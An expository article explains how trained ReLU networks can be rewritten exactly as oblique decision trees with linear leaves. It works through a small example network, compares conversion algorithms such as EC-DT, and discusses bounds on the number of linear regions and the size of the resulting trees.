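# Rewriting ReLU networks as decision trees and region-wise linear models

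## ReLU networks, their linear regions and decision trees

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes to fit a set of examples. Its hidden neurons are small computing units between the input and the output. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each hidden neuron ends by applying the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because this function is linear on either side of zero, the space of possible inputs divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the whole network, however deep, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A decision tree, a branching sequence of yes/no tests, can sort any input into its region. Anyone who has the weights can therefore, in principle, rewrite the network exactly as a decision tree with a linear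 formula at the end of each branch, or as a list of regions and their formulas.

Rewriting a ReLU network as a decision tree or a set of linear models is appealing because people can follow a small tree or a weighted sum, but not a trained network. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) tried this on a credit-risk model for home lending in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, citing regulatory scrutiny as one reason to understand how a model works. One worry is that the rewritten model will be too large to follow. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), who present conversion software in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, concede that the trees it produces are "possibly too complex to understand". It is therefore an open question whether an exact rewriting explains a network or only restates its complexity in another form.

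### Layers, neurons and a small example

The input to a network is a list of numbers x1, x2 and so on, such as a borrower's income and debts or the brightness of each pixel in an image. Neurons come in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) gives the standard definition, in which each hidden neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU to the total. The output layer does the same without the ReLU.

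One network small enough for hand arithmetic will serve throughout. It has two inputs, a first hidden layer of two neurons, a second hidden layer of one neuron, and one output:

- First hidden layer: z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 2, with outputs h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2).
- Second hidden layer: z3 = h1 − h2 − 1, with output g = ReLU(z3).
- Output: y = 2g − 1. The class is "yes" when y is positive and "no" otherwise.

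These weights don't come from data. A two-class network usually applies one more function to turn y into a probability. That function increases with y and equals one half at y = 0, so the sign of y determines the class.

For the input x1 = 2, x2 = −1, z1 = 2 − (−1) = 3, which is positive, so h1 = 3. The second unit has z2 = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU replaces with zero, so h2 = 0. In the second layer, z3 = 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so g = 2. The output is y = 2 · 2 − 1 = 3, and the class is "yes".

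### Activation patterns

In that calculation the first neuron was on (its z was positive), the second was off, and the third was on. The list (on, off, on), or 101 for short, is the *activation pattern* of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a string of zeros and ones with one digit for every neuron in the network. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) calls the same thing a "configuration". Conventions differ for a neuron whose z is exactly zero. Here it counts as off, but the choice doesn't affect the network's output because ReLU outputs zero either way.

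The pattern matters because switching is the only thing in a ReLU network that is not linear. A neuron that is on outputs z itself. A neuron that is off outputs 0, which is 0 times z. Once the switches are fixed, only weighted sums of weighted sums remain, and those collapse into a single weighted sum of the original inputs. With the pattern 101, for instance, h1 equals x1 − x2 and h2 equals 0, so z3 = x1 − x2 − 1. The output becomes

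y = 2(x1 − x2 − 1) − 1 = 2x1 − 2x2 − 3.

At (2, −1) this gives 4 + 2 − 3 = 3, as before. It also gives the right answer at every other input with the pattern 101, and there are infinitely many of those. (Strictly, a formula with a constant term is "affine"; most of this literature says "linear", and so will the text below.)

The *effective weights* of a neuron or an output are its weights when it is written directly in terms of the network's input, with the pattern of the earlier layers fixed. Under the pattern above, z3 has effective weights 1 and −1, with constant −1. The formula for y is the *regional linear model*.

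### Regions, and why they are convex

A *region* is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. For the pattern 101 three conditions have to hold:

- neuron 1 on: x1 − x2 > 0
- neuron 2 off: x1 + x2 − 2 ≤ 0
- neuron 3 on: x1 − x2 − 1 > 0

The last condition implies the first, so two straight lines are enough to bound the region. It is an unbounded wedge that opens downwards from its corner at (1.5, 0.5).

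Every region of a ReLU network is convex, which means that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear expression changes at a constant rate along a segment, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them. The points that satisfy one linear inequality, which are all the points on one side of a flat boundary, therefore form a convex set. A region is the overlap of several such sets, and the overlap of convex sets is also convex.

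The deeper layers' conditions are also linear, but only among inputs that satisfy the earlier layers' conditions. Over the whole plane, z3 is not a linear function of x1 and x2. The first layer's conditions are linear everywhere, and among inputs that satisfy them, the first layer's outputs are linear in x. The second layer's sums are then linear too, so its on/off conditions are linear inequalities, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) give this argument in full in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove convexity for any activation function made of straight pieces, such as "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

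Each region is convex, so if two loan applicants fall in the same region, every applicant on the line between them does too, and the same formula applies to them all.

Raghu and colleagues drew the on/off boundaries in input space for a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of four neurons each. The first layer's boundaries are four straight lines. The second layer's boundaries bend wherever they cross a first-layer boundary, and the third layer's bend wherever they cross a boundary from either earlier layer. The example network has one such bend. The boundary of neuron 3 runs along x1 − x2 = 1 up to (1.5, 0.5), where h2 becomes positive and the boundary turns.

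A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N activation patterns, and usually far fewer. Sudjianto and colleagues count 22 regions in a toy network with six hidden neurons, where the maximum is 64.

Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in use, and they trace small errors in published work to the confusion. Some authors group inputs by activation pattern, as here. Others group them by the function the network computes, and merge neighbouring regions whose formulas coincide. Hanin and Rolnick point out that this can happen when an entire layer is off, because the output is then constant across many patterns. Merged regions need not be convex. The counts can differ widely even for a tiny network. Stargalla and colleagues describe one with two inputs that has seven regions by activation pattern, two of them with no area, but computes a function with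 only three linear pieces. Counts from different papers are therefore comparable only when the papers use the same definition.

### Two kinds of test and two kinds of leaf

A decision tree starts at a root, tests the input, follows the branch for "true" or "false", and repeats this until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf, which gives the answer. In the most familiar kind, called *axis-aligned*, each test compares one variable with a threshold, such as x1 > 3, so the tests cut the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. An *oblique* tree compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, such as x1 − x2 > 1, and cuts the space into pieces with slanted flat sides. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, show that where the true border between two classes is slanted, an axis-aligned tree has to approximate it with a staircase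 of many small steps. Their caution that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may still contain more information in total, because each of its tests is longer, applies to everything below.

The on/off condition of a ReLU neuron is an oblique test, so an exact rewriting is an oblique tree unless every test has only one nonzero effective weight, which is unusual. No finite axis-aligned tree can reproduce a slanted boundary; Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, note that it would take infinitely many single-variable rules. The rewriting therefore loses some of its appeal, because a weighted sum of thirty variables is much harder to grasp than a test like "income above 40,000".

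A leaf can hold either a constant, which gives every input arriving there the same answer, or a linear model, which computes the answer from the input. The output y of a ReLU network generally varies with the input within a region, so a tree that reproduces y needs linear models at its leaves. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a formal proof that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, meaning one whose layers pass their results only forwards. If only the class matters, constants are enough, because one more oblique test at each leaf, y > 0, separates "yes" from "no".

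### Rewriting, training and imitating

Papers that promise a decision tree from a neural network can mean quite different things by it.

Exact rewriting takes a trained network and preserves the function it computes. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, stresses that the tree is equivalent to the network, so it keeps both the network's accuracy and its mistakes. The tree's tests come directly from the network's weights, without fitting or data. The drawback is that the network determines the tree's size. One can remove branches that no input reaches, but cannot choose a size in advance, such as ten leaves.

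A second line of work trains a network that is a tree from the outset. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, build what they call a *locally constant network*, whose output depends only on the region the input falls in. They prove that these networks and oblique trees with constant leaves can represent exactly the same functions. Their aim is a better way to learn trees. For 100 examples with 10 variables, Murthy and colleagues' counts come to 1,000 distinct axis-aligned splits and up to about 18 quadrillion oblique ones, so a program can try all the axis-aligned splits but not all the oblique ones. Lee and Jaakkola replace that search with gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights a little at a time. The trained model and the tree are the same function, so there is no separate network left to explain.

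A *surrogate* is a simpler model fitted to imitate a network, typically by growing a small tree on the network's outputs for many inputs. Its maker chooses its size and can restrict it to short, single-variable tests. The surrogate may disagree with the network, so readers need to know its *fidelity*, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the two agree. Chu and colleagues object that a simple imitator never works exactly as the network does. That is a fair general warning, but how much the difference matters depends on where the two disagree and what the surrogate is for.

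### Origins

Well before ReLU became common, researchers in the 1990s wrote many programs to extract rules from neural networks. Nguyen and colleagues sort these programs by whether they use only a network's inputs and outputs (TREPAN is an example), work through its weights and hidden neurons (KT, MofN, NeuroRule), or combine the two. Early in that decade others did the reverse, as Lee and Jaakkola recount, and built networks from step functions and logic gates to reproduce given trees. The study of linear regions began separately. Pascanu and colleagues, and then Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, counted regions to explain why deep networks can represent more complicated functions than shallow ones with as many neurons. In 2018 Chu and colleagues introduced OpenBox, which explains a network by computing the linear classifier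 of each region in closed form. Nguyen and colleagues published an algorithm in 2020 that converts a ReLU classifier into an oblique tree layer by layer. In 2022 Aytekin extended the equivalence between networks and trees to convolutional and recurrent networks and to other activation functions, although the exact tree for a smooth activation is infinitely wide. By 2025 Monke and colleagues still saw gaps in the earlier treatments, including the handling of bias terms and the lack of an efficient algorithm for large networks.

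## Converting a trained network into an exactly equivalent tree

The tree has one level for each hidden neuron, in the order the network computes them, and every test on a level checks whether that neuron is on. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) describes the steps for small networks that control simulated robots and vehicles. The goal was to turn these networks into readable if-then programs.

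### The procedure

1. Start with the first hidden layer. Its neurons are weighted sums of the input already, so their effective weights are simply their own weights. Put the first neuron's test, z > 0, at the root, the second neuron's test on both branches below it, and continue until every neuron in the layer has a level.
2. On each branch, the answers so far show which of these neurons are on. Keep the formula of every neuron that is on, and replace the formula of every neuron that is off with zero.
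3. For a neuron in the next layer, multiply these formulas by the neuron's weights, add them up and add its bias. The result is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant, valid on this branch. Test whether it is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later layer. After the last hidden neuron, do the same with the output's weights and write the resulting formula at the leaf.

In matrix form, let E and c be one layer's effective weights and constants on some branch. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in that layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and let W and b be the next layer's weights and biases. The next layer's effective weights are W·D·E, and its constants are W·D·c + b.

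Orfanos and Lelis prove by induction on the layers that the tree is exact. Along any input's path, each first-layer test computes the neuron's true z, so the path records the true on/off states. If the z values and states are correct up to some layer, keeping the "on" formulas and zeroing the others gives exactly the outputs that ReLU would give. The next layer's formulas are weighted sums of those outputs, so they also give the true z values. The same step gives the true output at the leaf.

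A network with N hidden neurons therefore gives a tree of depth N, with 2^N − 1 tests and up to 2^N leaves. Ten neurons give at most 1,024 leaves, while the maximum for thirty is more than a billion. Published depths for the same network can differ by one because Monke and colleagues count the output neuron as a level, and Orfanos and Lelis add a level for the class labels in classification trees.

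### The example network, unrolled

In the example network the root tests neuron 1, x1 − x2 > 0. Both nodes on the second level test neuron 2, x1 + x2 − 2 > 0. On the third level each of the four branches has its own version of neuron 3's test. Where neurons 1 and 2 are both on, for instance,

z3 = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 2) − 1 = 1 − 2x2,

so x1 drops out of the test altogether. If neuron 3 is on as well, the output is y = 2(1 − 2x2) − 1 = 1 − 4x2. The full tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tests and these 8 leaves:

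| Pattern | Neuron 3's z on this branch | y at the leaf | Can an input arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| 001 | −1 | −3 | no |
| 010 | 1 − x1 − x2 | −1 | yes |
| 011 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 − 2x1 − 2x2 | no |
| 100 | x1 − x2 − 1 | −1 | yes |
| 101 | x1 − x2 − 1 | 2x1 − 2x2 − 3 | yes |
| 110 | 1 − 2x2 | −1 | yes |
| 111 | 1 − 2x2 | 1 − 4x2 | yes |

The two impossible leaves have neuron 1 off and neuron 3 on. When neuron 1 is off, h1 is zero and z3 = −h2 − 1, which can never exceed −1. Six leaves remain, one for each region of the network.

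The input (2, −1) follows the path on, off, on, and its leaf gives 2·2 + 2 − 3 = 3, matching the network's output. The input (3, 0) turns all three neurons on. The network computes z1 = 3, z2 = 1, z3 = 1 and y = 1, and the leaf formula 1 − 4x2 also gives 1.

The network has 11 weights and biases. The full tree has 45 numbers, three per test and three per leaf, all calculated from those 11. Lee and Jaakkola count this sharing of parameters as an advantage of the network form, because M neurons can represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves.

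### Smaller trees for the same function

Deleting the two impossible leaves makes the tests above them unnecessary, leaving five tests. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) describes two general reductions that never change the output. One removes a test whose answer already follows from the tests above it, as happened here. The other merges any two parts of the structure that compute the same function, so several branches can lead into one shared node and the tree becomes a graph.

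The second reduction simplifies the example further. When neuron 1 is off, both outcomes of neuron 2's test give y = −1, so a leaf with −1 can replace the test. The root can then be removed too, because the subtree below its "on" branch gives the correct output for every input. An input with x1 ≤ x2 fails the test x1 − x2 > 1, and if x1 + x2 > 2 as well, then x2 > 1, so it fails the test x2 < 0.5. The three remaining tests reproduce y exactly without neuron 1's own test: x1 + x2 > 2 at the root, then x1 − x2 > 1 below "no" and x2 < 0.5 below "yes".

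If only the class matters, two tests are enough. The class is "yes" when y = 2g − 1 is positive, which means that g is above 0.5 and h1 − h2 is above 1.5. That can only happen with neuron 1 on. In that case h1 − h2 is z1 minus the larger of 0 and z2, which equals the smaller of z1 and z1 − z2, or in terms of the input, the smaller of x1 − x2 and 2 − 2x2. For the smaller of two numbers to exceed 1.5, both must. The class is therefore "yes" exactly when

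x1 − x2 > 1.5 and x2 < 0.25.

The reductions alone do not produce this tree. Applied to the class, they stop at x1 + x2 > 2, followed by x1 − x2 > 1.5 on one side and x2 < 0.25 on the other. One of these three tests is unnecessary, even though none follows from another and no two parts compute the same function. Schlüter and colleagues therefore do not promise a canonical form, which would be a single standard smallest graph for each function. Decision diagrams have such forms when their yes/no variables are independent and tested in a fixed order. In a network, the on/off tests depend on one another, and a later neuron's test changes with the path. Imposing a single order on all versions of these tests could make the graph doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

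Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid creating impossible branches. Before adding a test, their program checks whether the inputs that reach that point can give both answers. Each check is a linear programme, a standard type of problem for which fast solvers exist. The tree can still be larger than necessary. In their example, a network with one hidden neuron and three possible actions becomes a tree that tests x1 > 0 and then x1 > 0.001. Two of the three leaves give the same action, so the second test alone would have been enough.

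### EC-DT and its approximate variant

The earlier algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues, EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree), builds the full tree first. For each leaf, it uses the list of on/off answers to multiply out the effective weights and writes one inequality per neuron. It then discards every leaf whose inequalities contradict one another. Their small example is a network without biases for exclusive-or, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The resulting tree has four cases, one of which is invalid.

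Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on 20 problems: one synthetic task, 17 benchmark data sets and two tasks for a simulated sheepdog. The networks had two hidden layers of five neurons each. EC-DT's trees matched the network on every test input. Depending on the problem, they averaged between about 10 and 282 rules (one per leaf), out of a possible 1,024.

EC-DT builds the whole tree before discarding any of it, so construction time grows rapidly with the number of neurons. On a particle-physics data set, it took 1.94 seconds for a network with 10 hidden neurons, about 34 minutes for 20, and about 24 days for 30. Each ten additional neurons multiplied the time by roughly a thousand, close to the 2^10 expected if each neuron doubles it. For a single input, however, only one path matters, and EC-DT can write out that path's inequalities in a few milliseconds.

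Their approximate variant, Extended C-Net, replaces the last part of the tree with a learned one:

1. It runs a set of examples through the network and records the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. It trains an ordinary axis-aligned tree, using a standard program called C5, to predict the class from those outputs.
3. It builds the exact tree for all the earlier hidden layers.
4. It uses the effective weights to translate each threshold on a last-layer neuron back into a condition on the original inputs.

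The variant, Extended C-Net, gives up exactness in return for shorter rules and usually fewer of them. Its average fidelity on test inputs ranged from 86.8% on the particle-physics data to 99.96% on data about room occupancy. For recognising human skin from the red, green and blue values of a pixel, it produced about 8 rules on average, compared with 29 for EC-DT, the exact method, and its predictions matched the network's on 92.6% of test pixels. One of its skin rules has six conditions, while the corresponding EC-DT rule has eleven. On three of the 20 problems, however, Extended C-Net produced more rules than EC-DT.

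Even when fidelity is high, the disagreements can matter. On the sheepdog's collecting task, Extended C-Net matched the network 99.45% of the time. In one of the mismatches, the best move was north, to line up behind a straying sheep. The network and the exact tree both output north, but Extended C-Net's approximate tree output south.

### Trees from small trained networks

Aytekin demonstrates the conversion on two toy problems. The first network was trained to fit y = x² on points between −2.5 and 2.5. It has one input and two hidden layers of two neurons, so its full tree has 2^4 = 16 leaves. With a single input, every test reduces to a threshold on x, so redundant tests are easy to spot. For example, if x is below −1.16, it must also be below 0.32, so the second test is unnecessary. Removing such tests leaves 5 leaves, which correspond to five connected straight lines that approximate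 the parabola. Two faults are easier to see in this smaller tree than in the weights. The thresholds are not symmetric around zero, so the network hasn't learned that x² is the same for x and −x. The outermost lines also continue straight forever, so the error grows without limit outside the training range.

The second network separates two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane. Its cleaned tree has many more regions. Some fit closely around the training points, some stretch to infinity, and some contain no training points. For an input in an empty region, the network still returns a confident-looking class, though no training example there supports it.

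Aytekin also compares the number of parameters and operations each form needs. For y = x², the network has 13 parameters and the cleaned tree has 14. One prediction takes 4 comparisons and 16 multiplications and additions in the network, but 2.6 comparisons on average and 2 multiplications and additions in the tree. For the half-moon data, the tree has 39 parameters and the network has 15, while a prediction takes 4.1 comparisons on average in the tree and 5 in the network. The tree is larger because it stores a formula for every branch, but it needs less arithmetic because each input follows only one branch. This advantage holds for small networks, as Aytekin now acknowledges in the abstract, since the number of branches can double with every neuron.

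Aytekin also weakened the abstract's claim about interpretability. Version 1, of 11 October 2022, called neural networks "interpretable by design". Version 3, posted two weeks later, replaces that phrase with the hope that the work "paves the way to tackle their black-box nature". The claim of equivalence is as strong as before, but Aytekin no longer infers from it that people can understand the network. That inference was invalid, because a network can have an equivalent tree without being understandable.

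The smallest tree that Orfanos and Lelis obtained from a network is simple enough for people to follow. The network has a single hidden neuron and learned to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which takes a run-up on the opposite slope. Its tree has one test and two linear formulas, in which the car's velocity far outweighs its position. Orfanos and Lelis simplified the tree to an approximate rule that is easier to remember: if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise accelerate right. The exact tree scored 92.8 on average and the simplified rule 92.2, where 90 counts as solving the task.

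They also suggest shortening the tests by penalising large weights during training, so that many weights become zero. This works well with one hidden layer, because the weights in the tests are the network's own. In deeper layers, an effective weight is a sum of products along many paths through the network, so it is rarely exactly zero.

An exact tree can be useful for verification even if nobody reads it. Chang and colleagues convert controllers to trees to prove properties of them, such as that a car starting anywhere in a given interval will reach the hilltop in time. Whatever they prove about the tree also holds for the network, which would not be true of an approximate tree. Checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network on the car problem, and up to twice as fast on a pole-balancing problem.

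### Biases and other activations made of straight pieces

The procedure above treats biases as constants, as Orfanos and Lelis do. Monke and colleagues instead add an extra input that always equals 1 and pass it unchanged through every layer, so that each bias becomes an ordinary weight. In the example network, z2 = x1 + x2 − 2 becomes z2 = x1 + x2 − 2·x0, with x0 fixed at 1.

Leaky ReLU changes only step 2, which now multiplies the formula of an "off" neuron by the activation's small factor a instead of replacing it with zero. The tree keeps its shape, but the leaves where every neuron is off are generally no longer constant. If the activation function has r > 2 straight pieces, each node has r branches, and the maximum number of leaves rises from 2^N to r^N.

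### Convolutions, pooling and skip connections

A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides a small grid of weights called a filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The conversion requires only weighted sums. Monke and colleagues flatten the image into one long list of numbers and write the layer as a large, mostly zero matrix in which the filter's weights repeat from row to row. The rest of the procedure stays the same. The repeated weights do not make the tree smaller, because each position of the filter counts as a separate neuron with its own on/off state. A single 3-by-3 filter with one bias has 10 parameters, but on a 28-by-28 image it has 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so it adds 676 levels to the tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* uses the same flattening for graph networks, which combine values from connected nodes.

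Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Each value has a known linear formula on the current branch, so checking whether a is larger than b is the linear test a − b > 0. Monke and colleagues compare every pair, which takes 6 tests for a window of four values. A knockout, in which only the larger value of each pair is compared again, would need only 3 on any path. The largest value's formula then becomes an input to the next layer. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so it needs no tests.

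Skip connections carry a layer's output past one or more later layers. On any branch, the earlier outputs are already expressed as formulas in the input, so the conversion can use those formulas where the connection arrives. Orfanos and Lelis work out this conversion for densely connected networks, where every layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it. The program must keep the earlier formulas in memory, but the tree gains no extra levels.

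### Recurrence and gates

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden values back in at the next step. If the sequence has a fixed length, the network can be unfolded into an ordinary deep network that uses the same weights at every step. A neuron may be on at one step and off at the next, so the tree needs a separate test for it at each step. Monke and colleagues find that the tree's depth is the number of hidden neurons times the number of steps, so a network with ten hidden neurons and twenty steps gives a tree with 200 levels.

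Many practical recurrent networks, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), also contain gates, which multiply the output of one layer by the output of another. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* shows that fixing the activation pattern of such a network no longer gives a linear model. Each factor is linear in the input, but their product contains squares and products of the inputs, such as x1·x2. The next layer's tests then have curved boundaries, which an oblique tree cannot represent exactly.

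### The final softmax

A network with several classes has one output per class and usually ends with softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities. Softmax is curved, but it preserves order, so the tree can find the most probable class by comparing the outputs directly. Orfanos and Lelis put these comparisons at the bottom of the tree. The first test compares outputs 1 and 2, the next compares the larger of the two with output 3, and so on. With k classes, each path needs k − 1 of these tests. If the probabilities themselves are needed, Monke and colleagues leave softmax out of the tree, compute the outputs in the leaf, and apply softmax afterwards. The same approach works for any other function at the end of the network, because no later test depends on its result.

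### Smooth activations

A finite tree with linear models at its leaves can only compute a function made of finitely many flat pieces. A network whose hidden neurons use a smooth activation, such as tanh or the sigmoid, generally computes a function that is curved almost everywhere, so no such tree can match it exactly. Aytekin's infinitely wide tree keeps the equivalence by giving each possible value of z its own branch. That tree is mathematically valid, but it can't be written down because it has infinitely many branches.

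Monke and colleagues suggest replacing a curved activation function with a chain of straight pieces. The resulting tree exactly matches the altered network and approximates the original. Using more pieces improves the approximation but can make the tree much larger. With four pieces per neuron, ten neurons can produce 4^10 (about a million) leaves, compared with at most 1,024 for ReLU.

### Normalisation layers

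Normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network to make training more stable. Aytekin treats the popular kinds as linear and absorbs them into the weights of a neighbouring layer. For batch normalisation this is correct once training is over. During training, that method subtracts the mean of each neuron's values over the current batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation, so the result for one example depends on the others. After training, it uses a stored mean m and a stored standard deviation s, followed by a learned scale p and shift q. A neuron with weights w and bias b then computes

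p · (w·h + b − m) / s + q,

where h is the output of the previous layer. This is the same as a neuron with weights p·w/s and bias p·(b − m)/s + q. The normalisation disappears into the new weights, and the tree needs no further tests.

A network with layer normalisation between its hidden layers has no exact finite tree of the kind described here, even if all its neurons use ReLU. Layer normalisation calculates the mean and standard deviation afresh for every input, from the layer's current values. Subtracting the mean is linear, but dividing by the standard deviation is not, because the divisor changes with the input. For example, layer normalisation turns the values 1, 2 and 3 into roughly −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the original values to 2, 4 and 6 gives the same result, but changing their proportions, for example to 1, 2 and 4, gives a different one. No function made of finitely many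 linear pieces behaves like this. If scaling the values up never changes the result, each piece must be constant, and then gradual changes in the proportions could not change the result gradually.

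## Estimating and limiting the size of the tree

A network with N hidden neurons has a full tree of up to 2^N leaves, but inputs reach only the leaves that correspond to regions. An upper bound on the number of regions, which one can calculate before converting the network, therefore also bounds the number of leaves left after the impossible branches are pruned. This bound depends on the number of inputs as much as on the number of neurons, so a wide network with two inputs can have a manageable tree when a narrower one that takes images as input does not.

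### One hidden layer

With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line. Suppose the plane already contains k − 1 such lines. A new line crosses each of them at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most k stretches, and each stretch splits one region in two. The k-th line therefore adds at most k regions, and n lines give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions, which equals 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2. With d inputs the lines become flat boundaries of d − 1 dimensions, and a similar argument gives the general limit

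C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Montúfar and colleagues take this formula from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky. The theorem also shows that the boundaries reach the limit exactly when they are in general position, which for two inputs means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point. Trained weights nearly always satisfy this, so for a single layer the formula is close to a true count over the whole input space. If the inputs are confined to a box, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the count can be lower, because some boundaries cross outside it.

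For a layer of 64 neurons the formula gives:

| Number of inputs | Most regions possible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 5 | 8,303,633 |
| 10 | about 1.8 × 10^11 |
| 64 or more | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 |

When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2^n and every pattern can occur. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs, so for a layer of 64 neurons that takes the whole image as input, the formula does not reduce the count below 2^64.

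### Several hidden layers

Inside one region of the first layer, the second layer's sums are linear in the input. The same formula therefore gives an upper limit on how many pieces the second layer can cut that region into, and multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a limit for the whole network. For two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the limit is 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 for each layer and 529² = 279,841 for the network. The number of conceivable patterns is again 2^64.

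For the example network, the product gives a limit of 4 × 2 = 8 regions, but the network has only six. Part of the gap arises because the second layer receives only zeros where both first-layer neurons are off, so it cannot divide that region. Accounting for this lowers the limit to seven.

Montúfar and colleagues show how near a deep network can come to such products with a construction that folds the input space. Adding the outputs of a few neurons that act on the same input variable, with alternating signs, produces a zigzag whose linear pieces all cover the same range of output values. If p neurons act on each of d inputs, the layer maps p^d separate boxes of the input space onto a single box. Any pattern that later layers compute on that box then appears in all p^d boxes, and the next layer can fold again.

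A ReLU network with two inputs and five hidden layers of 10 neurons can have about 21.9 million regions. Each of the first four layers can make 5² = 25 copies of the regions that later layers create, and the last layer can cut its input box into 56 pieces, which gives 25^4 × 56 regions. The same 50 neurons in a single layer give at most 1,276.

Montúfar and colleagues chose those weights by hand. They point out that a small change to the weights does not destroy any of the regions, so a random network has some chance of being this complicated, though perhaps a very small one. Hanin and Rolnick calculated the average for random weights. They found that, within a box of fixed size, a network of any depth with N neurons and d inputs has an expected number of patterns of at most about N^d/d!, up to a constant factor. For 50 neurons and two inputs, N^d/d! is 1,250, which is close to the single-layer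 figure and far below 21.9 million. In their experiments, the counts stayed of this order during training, even when the task was to memorise examples.

For a network with N neurons and d inputs, N^d/d! is a sensible first guess at the tree's size when d is small, and 2^N is the only general limit when d exceeds N. For a particular trained network, running a large sample of input points through it and counting the distinct activation patterns gives a lower bound on the number of leaves in the unmerged tree. This takes seconds for a small network.

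### A small network that needs a large tree

Pruning removes branches that no input reaches, so it cannot shrink the tree of a function that really has many pieces. The tent map, a standard example in mathematics, shows how few neurons such a function may need. It is

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T twice gives a function with four pieces: 4x, 2 − 4x, 4x − 2 and 4 − 4x, each on a quarter of the interval from 0 to 1. At x = 0.3, for instance, T gives 0.6 and then 0.8, which agrees with 2 − 4 · 0.3. Every further application doubles the number of pieces, because T stretches each half of the interval over the whole of it, and the entire earlier zigzag then appears twice.

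Ten applications take ten hidden layers of two neurons each, with 61 weights and biases in all. The resulting function has 2^10 = 1,024 pieces. If we number the pieces from j = 0, the formula on piece j is 1,024x − j when j is even and j + 1 − 1,024x when j is odd, so no two pieces have the same formula. Because a leaf holds only one formula, any exact tree with linear models at its leaves needs at least 1,024 leaves for this network of 20 neurons.

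Merging does not make the tree smaller, because there are no duplicates to merge. Predicting only a class does not help either. If the class is "yes" when the output exceeds 1/2, it changes at 1,024 different values of x, and each change needs a test with its own threshold. A single prediction still takes little computation, because a balanced tree finds the right piece in about ten tests. The network can be described very briefly as "apply T ten times", but a tree can represent that repetition only by listing every piece.

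### Testing branches by linear programming

Most trained networks with few inputs are far from this extreme, and for them it is worthwhile to avoid creating impossible branches. At each node, the answers so far give a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming finds the largest and smallest values that the next neuron's z can take on inputs that satisfy them. If the largest value is zero or less, the neuron is always off there, and if the smallest is positive, it is always on. In either case the tree needs no test for that neuron, so the two impossible leaves of the example network would not be created.

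The amount of computation this method needs depends on the size of the finished tree, not on the number of conceivable patterns. Every node that survives has at least one surviving child, so no level has more nodes than the finished tree has leaves. The method solves two linear programmes per node, so it solves at most 2 × N × (number of leaves) in total. However, solvers work with rounded numbers, so a poorly chosen tolerance can cause the method to discard a very thin region, making the tree inexact there.

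Chang and colleagues build their controller trees in this way, and treat comparisons between output neurons like the tests for hidden ones. They prove that with the number of inputs, outputs and layers fixed, the tree's size grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. The exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, doubling the width can multiply the bound by 2^4 = 16 for two inputs and by 2^8 = 256 for four. For an image, the exponent would run into the hundreds, so the polynomial bound would be of little practical use.

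Their experimental results are consistent with this. The trees for pole balancing, which has four input variables, grew faster than those for the underpowered car, which has two. Pruning removed a larger share of the naive tree for networks with more layers. All the conversions finished in under 60 seconds, including those for car controllers with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

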